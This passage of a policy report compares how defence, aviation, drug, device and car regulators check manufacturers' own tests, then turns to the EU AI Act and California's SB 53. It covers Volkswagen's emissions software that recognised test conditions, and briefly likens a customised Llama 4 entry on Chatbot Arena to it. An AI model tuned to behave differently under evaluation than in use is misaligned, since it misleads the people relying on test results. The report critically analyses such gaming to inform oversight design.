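The biggest gap in coverage may be the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route that lets the services skip some of the usual steps when they develop or buy new equipment. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on this route. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 specifically to oversee more of them.

The cuts cannot be the whole explanation, because the law that gives DOT&E its powers does not mention the faster route. Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider explicitly requiring DOT&E to oversee these programmes in some form. Without that requirement, a service that expects a critical report has a reason other than speed to choose the faster route.

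### The Pentagon's reasons

The Department of Defense's memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), gave efficiency as the main reason. An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and said in a video that troops would "get what they need faster", as DefenseScoop reported. In November 2025 he made a broader argument, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

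This argument is serious because a drone that arrives two years late cannot protect anyone in the meantime, and an opponent may have learned to jam it by then. But a department that accepts more risk when buying weapons needs to find out whether the risk in combat has fallen, and operational tests are one of the main ways to do that before a war. The Pentagon also had not published the analysis behind its savings figure. Two Democrats on the armed services committees, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, asked for it in an August letter (U.S. Senate, 2026).

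To work faster, DOT&E plans to use data from a weapon's whole life, including the contractor's tests, and wants to reduce or even eliminate the "silos" between contractor, developmental and operational testing (*FY 2025 Annual Report*, 2026).

Sharing data between these stages is sensible if the contractor hands over all of it. The company may have flown the drone 500 times before the Army flies it 20 times, and ignoring those 500 flights would be wasteful. But if the company can choose which flights to share, DOT&E's evaluation would have the selection problem that operational tests are supposed to avoid. A contract could address this by giving the government automatic access to all flight logs, including those of failed and abandoned tests.

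Congress responded in December 2025 with changes that could both support and weaken independent testing. According to PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, an unofficial copy of the amended law, the Secretary of Defense must now request enough money for the director's duties and pay for outside research centres to assist. However, the director must make sure that operational testing supports the objectives of the department's buying system. A director could read this as a duty to deliver test results in time for decisions, but a Secretary who wanted fewer unfavourable reports might read it as a duty not to hinder purchases.

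### Who can read the reports

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this a proactive measure to strengthen operational security. POGO found that the files were still on the site on 17 August for anyone who knew the addresses, and published copies. Members of Congress demanded an explanation (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

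Security is a legitimate concern, since a list of a weapon's faults could help an enemy, and someone could combine details from many unclassified reports to learn more than any one reveals. But these reports had been written for release, and the law already lets the director put sensitive findings in a restricted version, provided that Congress also gets an unrestricted one. Members of Congress can still read the reports and use them to question the department, but journalists, taxpayers and soldiers' families have a harder time doing so.

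### Testing weapons that use AI

The rules on operational tests make no exception for AI. If the drone is part of a major programme, troops have to try it in realistic conditions, whether its software follows written rules or uses a trained model. The department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, also called for realistic developmental and operational tests.

An operational test avoids one of the difficulties that learned systems create for independent verification and validation. The testers do not have to explain how the model recognises a vehicle, only to observe how often it succeeds and what the soldiers do when it fails. The weakness of the method is that field tests are expensive, so there are few of them. If the drone completes 20 independent flights without a serious failure, the highest failure rate p that is still consistent with this result at 95 per cent confidence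 comes from

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14 per cent.

Twenty perfect flights therefore cannot rule out a drone that fails one time in eight.

DOT&E recommends using the statistical design of experiments to learn more from each flight. Testers vary several conditions at once according to a plan. If the conditions are day or night, jamming or none, open or wooded ground, and new or experienced crews, trying every combination would take 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 flights. With eight well-chosen flights, testers could estimate the separate effect of each condition, but they could not distinguish all the ways the conditions act together. The smaller test may be unsuitable for an AI system that fails mainly in unusual combinations, such as a wooded site at night with jamming.

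Simulation can cover many more combinations, and DOT&E wants to use it more widely. In its annual report, DOT&E insists that testers keep comparing a simulation's predictions with results from physical tests. It also stresses surveys of a system's operators, because their workload and frustration are hard to measure any other way. A soldier who gets too many false alarms from the drone may start to ignore it, and a test of the model alone would miss this.

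Software updates are harder to fit into this system because a report on the drone applies only to the version the soldiers flew. DOT&E proposes building diagnostics into software and collecting data after the weapon enters service. This could reveal a decline in performance, but only after troops have begun to depend on the new version.

### Buying a model that nobody specified

The department also buys off-the-shelf AI, such as general-purpose language models that companies already sell to the public. Developmental testers have no military requirement to check such a model against, so the department has to write one afterwards for each use, such as summarising maintenance records or drafting intelligence reports. The same model may be good enough for one use and not for another.

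The law requires an operational test for major weapon programmes. A subscription to a commercial model would often fall outside this requirement, although the director can designate additional programmes as major. A contractor's cybersecurity certification would not replace the test, because it covers how the company protects information, not how well its model works.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that section 1533 of the act requires a team to write a common framework for assessing AI that the department builds or buys. The framework must include standards for performance, test procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles. Congress did not settle how much of the evidence a vendor may supply, which is the most important detail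 for independence.

Other sections of the act cover parts of the problem. One requires common standards for "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can experiment with AI. Another requires policies for testing publicly available models that intelligence agencies use in classified environments. The act also bans the department from using AI from DeepSeek and from certain countries, with waivers for purposes such as research. The ban depends on a model's origin, so a good test result would not lift it.

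In a sandbox, the department could test a commercial model on old maintenance records for which staff already know the right answers, much as a hospital might test the X-ray model on its own past images. The department could withhold the questions from the vendor so that the vendor could not train a later version on them. But the test would reveal nothing about the model's training data.

### The British approach

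The UK's Ministry of Defence is still working out how to divide AI assurance between its own staff and outside companies. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent account in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*. They reviewed public documents and conducted 15 interviews with people in government and industry between August and October 2025.

The ministry's main policy on AI is JSP 936, *Dependable AI in Defence*. Responsible AI Senior Officers help different parts of the ministry turn the policy into checks that suit their systems. Interviewees found JSP 936 useful for starting conversations but wanted more detail. They said defence had "pockets of excellence" in testing generally, but called its AI assurance "nascent" or "not mature". One said colleagues saw assurance as standing still and thinking about a problem when they could be delivering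 something.

The ministry does some realistic testing through its own Experimentation and Trials Unit. It also relies on QinetiQ, a company that runs tests and evaluations at 16 of the ministry's sites under a long-term agreement. The government has some influence because it owns the sites and holds the contract, but QinetiQ also sells its own defence technology. If QinetiQ tested a product that competed with one of its own, it would resemble a type C inspection body, and the ministry would need to keep the company's testing separate from its technology business.

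In November 2025 the ministry launched an AI Model Arena, where suppliers test and demonstrate their models against each other for military uses. A shared set of tasks makes it harder for each supplier to choose a benchmark that favours its own model. Karner and colleagues point out that the format does not work well for AI built into a larger platform, such as a ship or an aircraft. The Arena could help the ministry choose a vehicle-recognition model for a drone, but the ministry would still have to test the drone itself.

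### Government thresholds, suppliers' tests

One of the government interviewees hoped for a system in which the government sets the criteria and pass marks, suppliers and other outside firms test against them, and the government then validates the product itself or through a third party. Karner and colleagues do not report any results from trying this.

Under the proposal, the vendor would no longer choose the question but would still do most of the expensive work. The proposal's value depends on the final check. Suppose the ministry requires the drone to detect 95 per cent of vehicles in a set of 400 images, but its true rate is only 93 per cent. The drone has about one chance in 15 of passing by luck. If the vendor can try ten different sets of images and submit the best result, that chance rises to about one in two. If the government then retested the drone on 400 new images, its chance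 of passing the retest would again be about one in 15. If the government only read the vendor's report, the threshold would offer much less protection.

The government would need skilled staff for these retests, and interviewees said defence was short of such people. It could hire third parties, but their competence is hard to judge, and secrecy limits the choice to firms with security clearance. Some interviewees also distrusted outside assurance, and one objected to a process entirely "outside of Crown control".

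Britain's security agencies have relied more on their own people. One intelligence organisation does most of its assurance in-house and uses external tools only for certain specialist tests. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, built a repository called Bailo, where each model has a descriptive card that goes through technical and policy reviews. The police, who have less expertise, gave the testing of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company.

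### A system card with a contract behind it

An earlier proposal aimed to improve the evidence that suppliers hand over. In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) drew on 28 interviews and a workshop with industry to design a system card for national security. The supplier and the government customer would complete this card together, unlike the system cards that AI developers publish. It would cover the system's mission, legal compliance, supply chain, performance, security and ethical issues, and would need updating as the system changed.

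The customer would tell the supplier in advance what counts as good evidence and which testing methods it accepts. Staff with technical, legal and ethical skills would then review the completed card. Contract clauses would require the supplier to disclose information it might otherwise withhold, such as the source of its training data. One interviewee called the origin of data the biggest issue with third-party AI.

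The contract is the strongest part of this proposal because a supplier that left out a known failure would be breaching it. But the supplier would still write much of the evidence, and Powell and Oswald acknowledged that suppliers often have significant bargaining power. A large AI company may refuse special terms for a customer that brings in a tiny share of its revenue. The framework also allows for customers who have no relationship with the supplier and would have to collect the evidence themselves. Powell and Oswald recommended trials on real systems because they had illustrated the framework only with hypothetical cases.

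### What other buyers could copy

The Pentagon can pay for prototypes, build test ranges and order troops to take part in tests, which few other buyers can do. It is also the only large customer for many weapons, so the contractor has to accept its terms. By contrast, if a hospital refuses the X-ray model, the vendor loses only one sale. Even the Pentagon loses much of its advantage when it buys a commercial language model with millions of other users.

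Smaller buyers could regain some of this power by acting together. A group of hospitals could pay for a shared test laboratory and agree not to buy any X-ray model it has not tested. Karner and colleagues see similar advantages in public laboratories that several government bodies could use. But they warn that such a laboratory could become a bottleneck, and that general tests may miss problems that arise when a particular organisation installs the product.

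The separation between testers and buying officials would be easier to copy. A military programme manager whose career depends on the drone may want a good result as much as the contractor does, and a hospital executive who has promised that AI will shorten waiting times may want one just as much. Either buyer's own test would be independent of the vendor but could still be biased. DOT&E's staff do not work for the officials who buy the weapon, and a hospital could similarly give the test to radiologists who had no part in choosing the product.

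Such an arrangement can also weaken easily, as it did in defence in 2025, when the director kept nearly all of the office's legal powers but lost most of the people who used them. A buyer that wants its testers to survive a change of leadership would have to protect their budget as well as their authority, and require their report before a decision that managers cannot avoid. The hospital, for example, could bar anyone from signing the contract until the board has received the radiologists' unedited report.

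## How do aviation, medicine and car regulation handle manufacturers' own tests?

The Pentagon can test its own weapons because it buys a limited number of them. A civilian regulator has to decide whether thousands of different products may go on sale, and it lacks the staff and money to test them all. Even strict regulators of aircraft, drugs and cars therefore rely mostly on tests that the manufacturer runs or pays for. Their systems differ in who sets the test protocol, sees the raw data and makes the final decision.

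### Delegation in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before US airlines can fly it. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets the regulations, and the FAA has to confirm that it does. For more than 50 years the FAA has delegated part of that confirmation to the industry. Under the present system, in place since 2005, a manufacturer can set up a unit of its own employees who certify the company's work on the FAA's behalf. The company pays them, but in this role they have a duty to represent the FAA.

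The manufacturer's engineers often understand a new system better than anyone at the FAA, and the agency has too few specialists to check everything. It meant to delegate the review of well-understood, low-risk designs and handle new or dangerous ones itself, but delegation went much further. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), four US manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

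The results seemed to justify this. Between 2010 and 2018, US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in total. But such a record can also hide a weakness in certification, because a design fault may cause a crash only under a rare combination of events.

### How the FAA lost track of one piece of software

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilots' command. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

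In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing cited the test repeatedly in internal documents but never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required Boeing to do so.

In June 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. One of them warned by email that calling it a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". The group planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim, and a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed. Boeing later told the committee that the group had decided to keep the name MCAS, but the committee replied that the group seemed to have kept it only for internal use.

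At first, MCAS could act only at high speed and could move the horizontal stabiliser, the movable surface on the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, so Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

Senior managers approved the change on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The official agreed, believing that MCAS still had its original limits. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew of the change, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

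Boeing also analysed what would happen if MCAS or its sensor failed. One analysis rated a sensor failure as potentially catastrophic but extremely unlikely. A later one, after the redesign, found that pilots could lose control if they took more than ten seconds to react. Boeing treated these as internal documents and did not submit them, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

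Meanwhile, the FAA was giving Boeing more of the certification work. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to the company. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all of them. The FAA had originally kept control of the safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated their final approval in the last months before certification. The Columbian reports that the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment recommended this delegation without knowing that MCAS had become more powerful. The FAA's test pilots did know about the change, because they had flown the new version.

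The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA first analyzed MCAS in detail itself in January 2019, between the two crashes.

Boeing says it told the FAA about the redesign many times and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. The committee accepts that some communications mentioned the redesign, but Boeing did not update the certification plans, which the FAA's engineers worked from. The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, and readers might suspect them of being hard on a Republican administration's FAA, but an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found many of the same weaknesses.

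That audit, the Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The FAA could follow that process and still misunderstand a dangerous system, because Boeing did not have to hand over its most worrying results and no single person at the FAA had to put together what the agency already knew.

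The Boeing employees who represented the FAA could have filled this gap. In December 2015 one of them asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, which later occurred. The question stayed inside Boeing. In an internal survey the following year, 39 per cent of these employees said they had experienced "undue pressure". They had the technical skill to see the problem, but Boeing controlled their careers, and no rule required them to report it.

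### The 2020 reforms and delegation today

Congress responded with a law that addressed several of these failures. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's summary of the law, *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), manufacturers must now give the FAA, airlines and pilots all safety-critical information about an aircraft. This includes information about any system that moves the flight controls without the pilot's input and could cause a serious accident if it failed. The FAA may not delegate certification of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond to that feature.

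The law also tries to protect company employees who act for the FAA. The agency must approve each new appointee. Neither the company nor the FAA may stop these employees from talking to FAA staff, and supervisors who harass or threaten them face fines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a company also may not give them work unrelated to their certification duties. The amendment notes on CustomsMobile show that Congress also repealed an instruction to the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's procedures manual.

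The fines are small for companies of this size. Breaking the disclosure rule can cost up to $1 million, while Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion. Boeing agreed to pay far more in 2021, over $2.5 billion, to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Most of that money was for airlines and victims' families.

A regulator's own tests can also go wrong if the manufacturer helps with them. When the FAA was deciding whether the 737 MAX could fly again, it ran simulator tests of pilots' reaction times, which Boeing had misjudged when the plane was first certified. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced these tests.

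The FAA still delegates certification work to manufacturers, and Boeing has recently regained one part of that authority. The FAA stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that a newly built aircraft is safe to operate, and are separate from approval of the design. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks. The two found production problems at comparable rates over eight months, according to the FAA (2026), and Boeing resumed issuing all the certificates on 20 July 2026.

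Alternating weeks between Boeing and the FAA made a useful experiment because the factory and the aircraft were the same whoever did the checking. Few industries have compared first-party and outside checks so directly. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results and that its own powers depended on them, so the trial cannot show how Boeing will behave when it gets less attention. It also provides little evidence about design approval, where the MCAS failure occurred.

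The FAA renewed Boeing's wider authority for three years from June 2025, instead of the usual five (FAA, 2025). The previous renewal was also for three years, because the official responsible wanted to see improvements first, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations are still listed as open, including one to update the rules for adding new technology to an old aircraft design.

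### Drug companies run the trials, but the FDA gets the data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also depends on manufacturers' tests, but it gets involved earlier and sees much more of the evidence. Before a company first gives a new drug to people, it must send the FDA a protocol stating who will take part, what treatment they will receive and what the trial will measure. The FDA has 30 days to object. Before the large trials that usually decide approval, the company normally discusses the design with the FDA and can ask it to agree to the design in writing.

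The company must also enter most later-stage trials in a public registry within 21 days of the first patient joining. It still designs and runs the trial, but it cannot secretly change the main question after seeing the results.

When the company applies for approval, it submits each patient's data along with its own analysis. FDA statisticians repeat the main calculations and try others. For example, they might check whether the drug still appears to work if they count everyone who dropped out as a treatment failure. Inspectors visit some of the clinics that took part and compare their patient records with the company's data. FDA staff then write their own reviews and decide whether to approve the drug.

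A study of antidepressants shows how much this access can matter. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with the journal articles about them. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, or 51 per cent. Journals published 37 of these. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive, and only three appeared as the FDA had judged them. A doctor who read every published article would therefore have found

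(37 + 11) ÷ (37 + 11 + 3) = 48 ÷ 51 = 94 per cent

of the trials positive. Selection of this kind may explain part of the sponsorship effect in published trials. The FDA could see past it because companies had to submit the trials that journals never published.

A regulator that has the data may still respond slowly. In 2000 the FDA learned of a trial in which 20 patients taking Merck's painkiller Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four taking an older drug. The journal article on the trial included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. Merck said the other three happened after the planned cut-off date. The FDA had the fuller figures, but the drug's label did not change until 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale until Merck withdrew it in 2004 after another trial found the same danger.

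Drug companies also fund much of the FDA's work through user fees, which they have paid since 1992. The fee for a full application was about $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025. A company owes the fee even if the FDA rejects the drug, and it cannot take its application to a more lenient American regulator. These two rules remove much of the usual danger in letting a company pay its examiner.

The fees could still affect decisions in another way, because the FDA agreed to review deadlines in return for them. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the underlying data. If the finding is right, the fees cause harm by hurrying reviewers rather than by making them favour a particular company.

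### A private certifier and the PIP breast implants

In Europe, manufacturers may certify many low-risk medical devices themselves, but riskier ones need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess them. Most notified bodies are private companies, and the manufacturer chooses and pays the one that assesses its device. The certificate is valid throughout the European Union. The X-ray model from the hospital example would normally need such a certificate.

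Brundage and colleagues describe this combination of self-declaration and outside review as effective for consumer products generally. Manufacturers must keep detailed technical files and accept legal responsibility, retailers and insurers ask for the paperwork, and authorities make spot checks and can order recalls. The system can fail when a manufacturer lies, as it did with Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants.

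For about a decade PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. The German company TÜV Rheinland, which had certified PIP's quality system, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. PIP's founder later told police that staff hid the evidence before these visits. TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants, though either might have exposed the fraud. The records could have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

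The French regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of ruptured implants increased. By then hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants. A court sentenced the founder to four years in prison.

TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it and that it had done what the law required. In 2017 the EU's highest court partly agreed, ruling that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they saw evidence that a device might not comply. In 2021 a Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

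The certifier was a genuine third party, and nobody showed that it had taken part in the fraud. Its weakness was that it checked PIP's procedures and documents, while the danger was in the implants. The hospital's management-system certificate has the same gap.

In 2000, when PIP wanted to sell saline-filled implants in the United States, an FDA inspector visited the same factory. The agency then sent a warning letter about serious failures in quality control. It did not discover the silicone fraud, which involved a different product, but PIP had not chosen the inspector and could not replace the FDA after an unfavourable report.

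EU medical device rules that took effect in 2021 require a surprise audit at least once every five years, with tests on product samples. National authorities and the European Commission also examine notified bodies more thoroughly before letting them certify devices. Manufacturers still choose and pay the notified bodies that certify their products.

### Two ways to approve a car

US law lets carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. A company tests a new model however it likes, declares that it complies and starts selling it without prior approval from the road-safety regulator, NHTSA. NHTSA then buys some new cars from ordinary dealers and has laboratories test them. If a model fails, NHTSA can order a recall and seek fines.

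NHTSA buys its test cars from dealers, which prevents the manufacturer from supplying a specially prepared car. But it tests only a small share of models, and only against existing standards. General Motors employees knew for about a decade about a faulty ignition switch that could turn off a moving car and disable its airbags. NHTSA received complaints but did not open a formal investigation. The company recalled the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

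European countries require cars to be approved before sale. A manufacturer submits a sample vehicle or gives access to one, and an authorised laboratory runs or witnesses the official tests. A national authority then approves the vehicle type, and the approval is valid in every EU country. The manufacturer pays for the tests and can choose which country to apply in, so authorities may compete for its business.

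The industry's best-known case of cheating got through approval before sale under this system, even though the system looks stricter than the American one. It also got through under US emissions rules, which, unlike US safety rules, require a government certificate before a car goes on sale.

### How Volkswagen passed the tests

In an official emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. All manufacturers face the same test, so none can choose an easier one. But Volkswagen knew the pattern in advance and wrote software that recognised it from signals such as the car's speed, the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

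The cheating came to light because researchers tested the cars outside the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. The group expected the cars to do well and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The team put portable measuring equipment in each car and drove it through cities, on motorways and up hills.

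Its 2014 report found that a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Volkswagen Passat by a factor of 5 to 20. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed tests in the laboratory of California's air regulator, so engineers could rule out faulty cars and focus on the difference between the laboratory and the road.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested them again and found that they still polluted too much. The regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency then threatened to withhold approval of the company's 2016 diesel models, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the cheating software. The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion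 in criminal and civil penalties, in addition to much larger settlements with customers and regulators.

Every official measurement in this case may have been accurate. The car met the limit in the laboratory but did not behave that way for customers. Meta's customised Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena was a milder case of the same problem. A fixed public test prevents a vendor from choosing its own test questions, but it also lets the vendor prepare for exactly what will be tested.

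The European Commission's own research centre had already reported in 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. National authorities were responsible for acting on such evidence, but some had a reason not to look closely because the carmakers they regulated were among their country's largest employers.

### Europe's changes after Volkswagen

Since 2017, new types of car in the EU have had to pass an emissions test on real roads as well as in the laboratory. The route and traffic vary, which makes the test harder for software to recognise. Regulators at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly because portable equipment is less precise, and later lowered this allowance.

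A wider reform took effect in September 2020. National authorities must now check cars that are already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year. A country with 2.8 million registrations would therefore have to carry out at least

2,800,000 ÷ 40,000 = 70 tests.

That is a small sample, but a single test can reveal a fault shared by every car of the same type. The European Commission can also run its own tests, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle, so a carmaker can no longer rely on a sympathetic regulator at home to make the final decision.

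### What separated the successes from the failures

The table compares the five systems as they now stand.

| System | Who produces the main evidence | What the authorities can see | Who decides | Who pays | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft design | Manufacturer | Company's submissions, which must include all safety-critical information | FAA, or the company's own unit for delegated work | Manufacturer pays its unit; taxes fund the FAA | Grounding, loss of delegation, fines |
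| US drugs | Manufacturer, through clinical trials | Data on each patient and records at the clinics | FDA | Manufacturer, through fixed fees, and taxpayers | Rejection, withdrawal from sale, prosecution |
| EU high-risk medical devices | Manufacturer | Technical files, the factory and samples of the product | Notified body that the manufacturer chooses | Manufacturer | Loss of certificate, ban on sale, prosecution |
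| US car safety | Manufacturer | Company records on request, and cars bought from dealers | Manufacturer, subject to later checks | Manufacturer; taxpayers fund the checks | Recall, fines |
| EU cars | Manufacturer and authorised laboratories | Official test results, and cars already on the market | National authority that the manufacturer chooses | Manufacturer; authorities pay for many later checks | Recall, fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle |

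The manufacturer produces most of the evidence in all five, so that alone cannot explain why some checks worked and others failed. Manufacturers' payments for the examination do not explain it either, since drug companies help fund the FDA. Who makes the decision matters less than it might seem. Government agencies wrongly approved both the 737 MAX and Volkswagen's diesel cars because they had not seen the evidence that mattered.

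Access to unfavourable results is a better explanation. The FDA knew about the failed antidepressant trials because companies had to submit them, while the FAA did not know about the ten-second simulator test because Boeing could keep the result to itself. A duty to submit everything works only if someone reads the results and acts on them, as the delay over Vioxx shows. It also depends on the company's honesty, so the FDA compares submitted data with clinic records.

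Surprise matters most when a company is willing to cheat. PIP could prepare for visits it knew about, and Volkswagen could prepare for a test whose details were public. Neither could easily have prepared for a tester who bought the product and chose the test conditions. Such a check is also fairly cheap because it needs only a few samples.

Large penalties did not prevent the worst cases, probably because the companies did not expect anyone to catch them. If a company sees a one-in-20 chance of detection, a penalty of $4.3 billion has an expected cost of

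0.05 × $4.3 billion = $215 million,

which it might accept in order to keep a profitable product on sale. Raising the chance of detection to one in two would have the same effect on this calculation as making the penalty ten times larger.

These explanations come from a handful of cases, most of which people studied because something had gone wrong. The cases therefore help explain how each system failed, but they can't be used to estimate how often failures happen. The reforms that followed in aviation, medical devices and cars all gave authorities more information or made their checks harder to predict.

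## When do AI rules accept a company's own word?

US carmakers can certify their own vehicles and sell them without prior approval, and several AI laws treat developers similarly. The company states that it meets the requirement and keeps records to support the statement. If an authority later finds the statement was false, it can fine the company, sue it or order it to withdraw the product.

Under self-attestation, the authority investigates only the cases it has reason to doubt, which saves it a great deal of work. The threat of punishment has to deter carelessness as well as dishonesty, since a vendor that barely tested its product may sincerely believe a false statement.

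### Internal control in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The rest fall into eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

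Article 43 requires providers, the Act's word for vendors, to use "internal control" in every area except biometrics. This is a self-assessment that involves no outside body, so a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would certify it alone. Providers of biometric systems may do the same only if they apply official standards or specifications, and otherwise need a notified body.

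Under internal control, the provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, that its technical file shows that the product meets the requirements, and that its development process and monitoring plans match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and keeps the file for ten years.

Annex IV requires the file to cover the system's purpose, design choices, training data, human oversight, cybersecurity, known risks, later changes and the standards the provider applied. The file must also describe how the provider tested the system and include the test logs and "all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible. A provider that filed only its best test report would have an incomplete file. The file is not public, but authorities can demand it. They can also get access to the training data and, under stricter conditions, the source code.

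The provider decides even earlier whether its product is exempt under Article 6, and documents its reasons. The article exempts systems in the listed areas that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. An authority can challenge the decision later.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for Annex III systems. The duties will now apply to those systems from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. They will apply to high-risk AI inside other regulated products from 2 August 2028, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU delayed the duties so that companies would have the necessary standards and guidelines first.

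Missing standards are a particular problem for self-assessment. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number, so the vendor of the hiring software could call almost any level appropriate, and an authority would struggle to prove otherwise. The Act does require the provider to state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, which gives buyers a specific claim to test.

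### Safety frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators were involved.

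California lets companies set their own risk limits and choose their own tests. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said the law requires a company to adopt any safety plan it likes, describe it honestly and follow it. The company may change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. It can be fined up to $1 million per violation for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or failing to follow its plan, though the law excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

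The reasoning behind this approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called it "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent defence in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. They describe a dilemma in which regulating early may lock in poor methods but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, the state trusts developers to design their own safeguards because they hold much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later. Government bodies are supposed to verify what the companies disclose.

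Some contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined organisations that the law affects. One writer now works at Anthropic and another at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports under SB 53. A member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These moves are another example of how small the circle of experts is, though they do not refute the argument.

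### How much California can verify

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that these summaries could become a formality unless the office analyses them and shares what it learns.

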